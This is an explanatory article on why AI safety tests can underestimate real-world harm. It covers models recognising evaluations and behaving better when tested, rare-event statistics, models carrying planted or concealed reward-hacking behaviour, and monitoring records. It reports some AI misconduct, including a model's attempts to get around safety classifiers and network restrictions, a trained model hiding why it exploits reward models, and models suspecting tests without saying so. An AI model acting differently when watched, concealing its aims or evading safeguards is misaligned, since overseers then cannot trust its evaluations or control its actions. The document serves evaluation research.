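Developers publish only some of the numbers that this calculation needs. Anthropic's automated behavioral audit runs its models through thousands of simulated scenarios, and a judge scores how far internal signs of test recognition connect to what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found a connection to a concrete choice in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that the documentation for Mythos 5.2 gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behavior.

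Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each had the best audit results of any Claude model at release, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), respectively. Better results alongside more recognition fit the pattern in the table, but real progress would also produce better results. The increase in recognition from 32% to 36% is small. At the compliance rates in the example, it would lower the measured rate only from 8.8% to 8.4%. It could explain a large improvement only if recognition affected behavior much more strongly than in the example.

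### Behavior too rare to appear in a test

A model that never misbehaves in a test may still do so in use. If the probability of harmful behavior is *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*.

A model that shows no harmful behavior in 300 trials could still have a rate of harmful behavior as high as about 1%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 harmful responses. Lowering that upper limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials with no harmful behavior.

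The trials also have to be independent. If researchers sample ten responses to each of 30 requests, and the model's behavior depends entirely on the request, they effectively have only 30 trials. The upper limit is then almost 10%.

Some behavior that developers have found in use is so rare that a test of this size could miss it. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic reports that these occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate of 0.01%, 300 independent trials would have a 3% chance of including at least one case.

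Anchoring doesn't remove this limit, but a signal fitted to a related behavior could help researchers choose what to test. Suppose a model misbehaves in response to 0.1% of requests, and half of those cases fall among the 1% of requests that the signal marks as riskiest. The rate among these requests is 5%, so testing 300 of them would produce about 15 cases, compared with 0.3 for 300 requests chosen at random. Testing only the riskiest requests would still miss the other half of the cases.

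The upper limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. If a model misbehaves only under a condition that the test never includes, such as a particular customer's name, even a million trials would not reveal it.

### Models that refuse alike and differ inside

Two models can pass the same test and still differ in ways that affect what happens later. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, created such pairs from Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair received only safety training. The other first trained on 1,000 harmful responses and then received the same safety training. Afterwards, both complied with an average of less than 0.5% of 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test, over three training runs.

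The researchers compared the models internally using the Jacobian lens, the tool behind SafetyAUC. For 800 harmful requests, they read the activations at four points in each model's reply and listed the 20 tokens that the activations made most available at each layer. A language model then counted the tokens that named a concrete harmful goal or method, such as "phishing" for a request about deception. Its input did not identify which model the tokens came from.

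Between 45% and 90% of the models' depth, the lists from the model with earlier harmful training contained more of these tokens on average. The difference was about 0.07 tokens per list in the smallest and largest models and 0.11 in the middle one, or roughly one extra token in every nine to fifteen lists. With a simpler lens that leaves out the Jacobian step, the difference disappeared in the smallest model.

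The researchers then trained both models in each pair on the same harmful responses. The table gives the compliance rates after 200 examples, and the last column corrects for the small differences at the start.

| Parameters | Safety training only | Harmful training first | Additional increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 18.5% | 25.4% | 6.7 points |
| 4 billion | 32.9% | 44.8% | 12.1 points |
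| 7 billion | 43.3% | 47.3% | 4.1 points |

The model with the harmful history deteriorated faster at all three sizes, but in the 4-billion-parameter model the gap had closed by 800 examples. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rates at 200 examples had a standard deviation of 7 to 8 points across training runs, so a 4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Anchoring the token counts to refusal would discard this difference. Both models in a pair give almost no harmful responses, so both get an anchored average near zero, and the grades can't be used to tell whether a higher count means a higher risk.

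A defender of anchoring could reply that this is the correct result, because models differ internally in countless ways and only a later outcome can show that a difference matters. Yang and colleagues report such an outcome, but they don't establish that the token count predicts it. Harmful training might raise the count and speed up later deterioration through separate mechanisms. The later training also reused the 1,000 harmful responses from the earlier training, so the second model may simply have relearned familiar material faster. The study lacks a comparison model with the same amount of additional harmless training, which would help to separate these explanations.

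The 4-billion-parameter model had the largest difference on both measures, but with only three model sizes, the same model would have the largest difference on both a third of the time by chance. The paper describes a regression on 400 separate requests that would test whether the internal difference predicts the later difference, but gives no result.

Some harmful aims might not produce the expected signal. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that a model which sees its harmful aims as good has no internal conflict for a probe to detect.

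### Anchoring on one behavior and testing on another

The unreported regression is an example of a more general check. Researchers fit a signal to harmful compliance and then test whether it predicts a different outcome, such as compliance after a fixed amount of harmful training. If the signal predicts this outcome better than the original compliance rate does, it contains information that the anchor lacks. A possible example is OpenAI's persona feature, which rose in a model that passed the main misalignment test but did worse on others.

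This check can determine whether a signal predicts one particular additional outcome, but a signal that fails may still predict others. Which outcome to test should depend on the threat. Compliance after harmful training matters a great deal for a model with public weights, which anyone can retrain, and less for one that users can reach only through the developer's service.

The second outcome also has to come from a measurement that the model does not recognize as a test. If the model recognizes both measurements as tests and behaves well in both, a signal could predict both outcomes accurately and still be wrong about how the model behaves in real use.

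### Models with planted behavior

Researchers can train a model to behave badly in a known way and then check whether an indicator detects it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the networks that score responses during training. The model was first trained on texts describing 52 supposed biases in reward models' scoring, including one toward recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal why.

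An AI agent then investigated the model with different sets of tools. A run counted as a success if the agent discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting such errors. The agent succeeded in 12% of runs when it had texts generated from the model's activations but no access to the training data, according to The Decoder. It almost never succeeded with conversation alone or with a sparse autoencoder.

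The result depended on which layer the researchers read the activations from. Texts from a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models and sometimes the invented study from the training texts. Texts from a layer two thirds of the way through described individual habits but not their common cause. By planting a behavior, researchers can therefore find out that a particular layer or signal misses something they know is present, which they can't do with an ordinary test.

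Researchers could test an anchored indicator the same way, by fitting the curve to ordinary requests and then taking readings on requests that trigger the planted behavior. If the curve predicted harmful behavior on 2% of the triggering requests and the model misbehaved on 90%, the indicator would have missed behavior that the researchers knew was there.

Success is harder to interpret, because behavior that researchers plant may be stronger or more uniform than behavior that arises in normal training. The investigating agent, the automatic grader and the target in this study were also all Claude models, and evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about another Anthropic assessment. In this study, people did grade 22 of the agent's reports to adjust the grader.

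### Changing the signal and measuring behavior again

Researchers can also check for this by suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested. If harmful behavior increases, the original test probably underestimated how often the model behaves harmfully in actual use.

Anthropic has tested several models while suppressing their recognition that they were being evaluated. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports the effects on longer audits and on honeypots, which are scenarios that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. In Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behavior, as thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The effect on deception was larger in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's document. Fewer than 1% of the transcripts in Opus 4.7's baseline audit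 mentioned an evaluation, so rare mentions of an evaluation don't guarantee that recognizing one has little effect.

The effect does not seem to grow steadily with each release. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. To correct an anchored curve, researchers would need to measure those effects as rates on the same requests with and without suppression.

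Even then, the corrected rate may be too low, because suppression rarely eliminates a model's recognition of tests. In the worked example, reducing the successor's recognition from 95% to 50% would raise its measured compliance from 2.5% to 7%, still well below the 11.5% in use. Researchers can measure how much recognition remains after the intervention.

The intervention can also cause errors in the other direction, since changing activations may disrupt a model in ways unrelated to test recognition. Comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size helps to rule this out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its standing instructions rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Shifting its activations from "reward" toward "penalty" produced more odd numbers than a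 random shift did, and every answer was still a number.

An intervention with this kind of control can show that a signal affects behavior and in which direction, but not how often the model would misbehave in real use, because its activations are never altered there.

### Records from real use

Incident records come from outside the tests, so they can show that a behavior occurs in use. For example, Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 found attempts to get around restrictions. The rate of less than 0.01% counts only the attempts that the monitor detected, so if it missed half of them, the true rate would be twice as high. Internal use at an AI company also probably includes few of the harmful requests that an anchored compliance rate describes.

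A clean record is weaker evidence, especially for a new model. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and earlier models had been in use for some time without consistently defying instructions, which was some evidence that Mythos Preview wouldn't either. But Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was so much more capable. Internal readings also suggested that in about 29% of the audit transcripts, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested without saying so.

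Developers can model new tests on real incidents, as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5. These tests cover situations that the original ones missed, but a model may also recognize them as tests.

The most direct check on an anchored curve is to compare its predictions for a random sample of real harmful requests with human grades of the model's responses. In the worked example, the successor's curve would predict about 10 harmful responses to 400 such requests if their readings resembled those in the test, but human graders would find about 46. A gap that large would show that the curve doesn't hold in use, whatever the cause. A developer can make this comparison only once people are using the model, so it can't inform the release decision unless a limited trial comes first.
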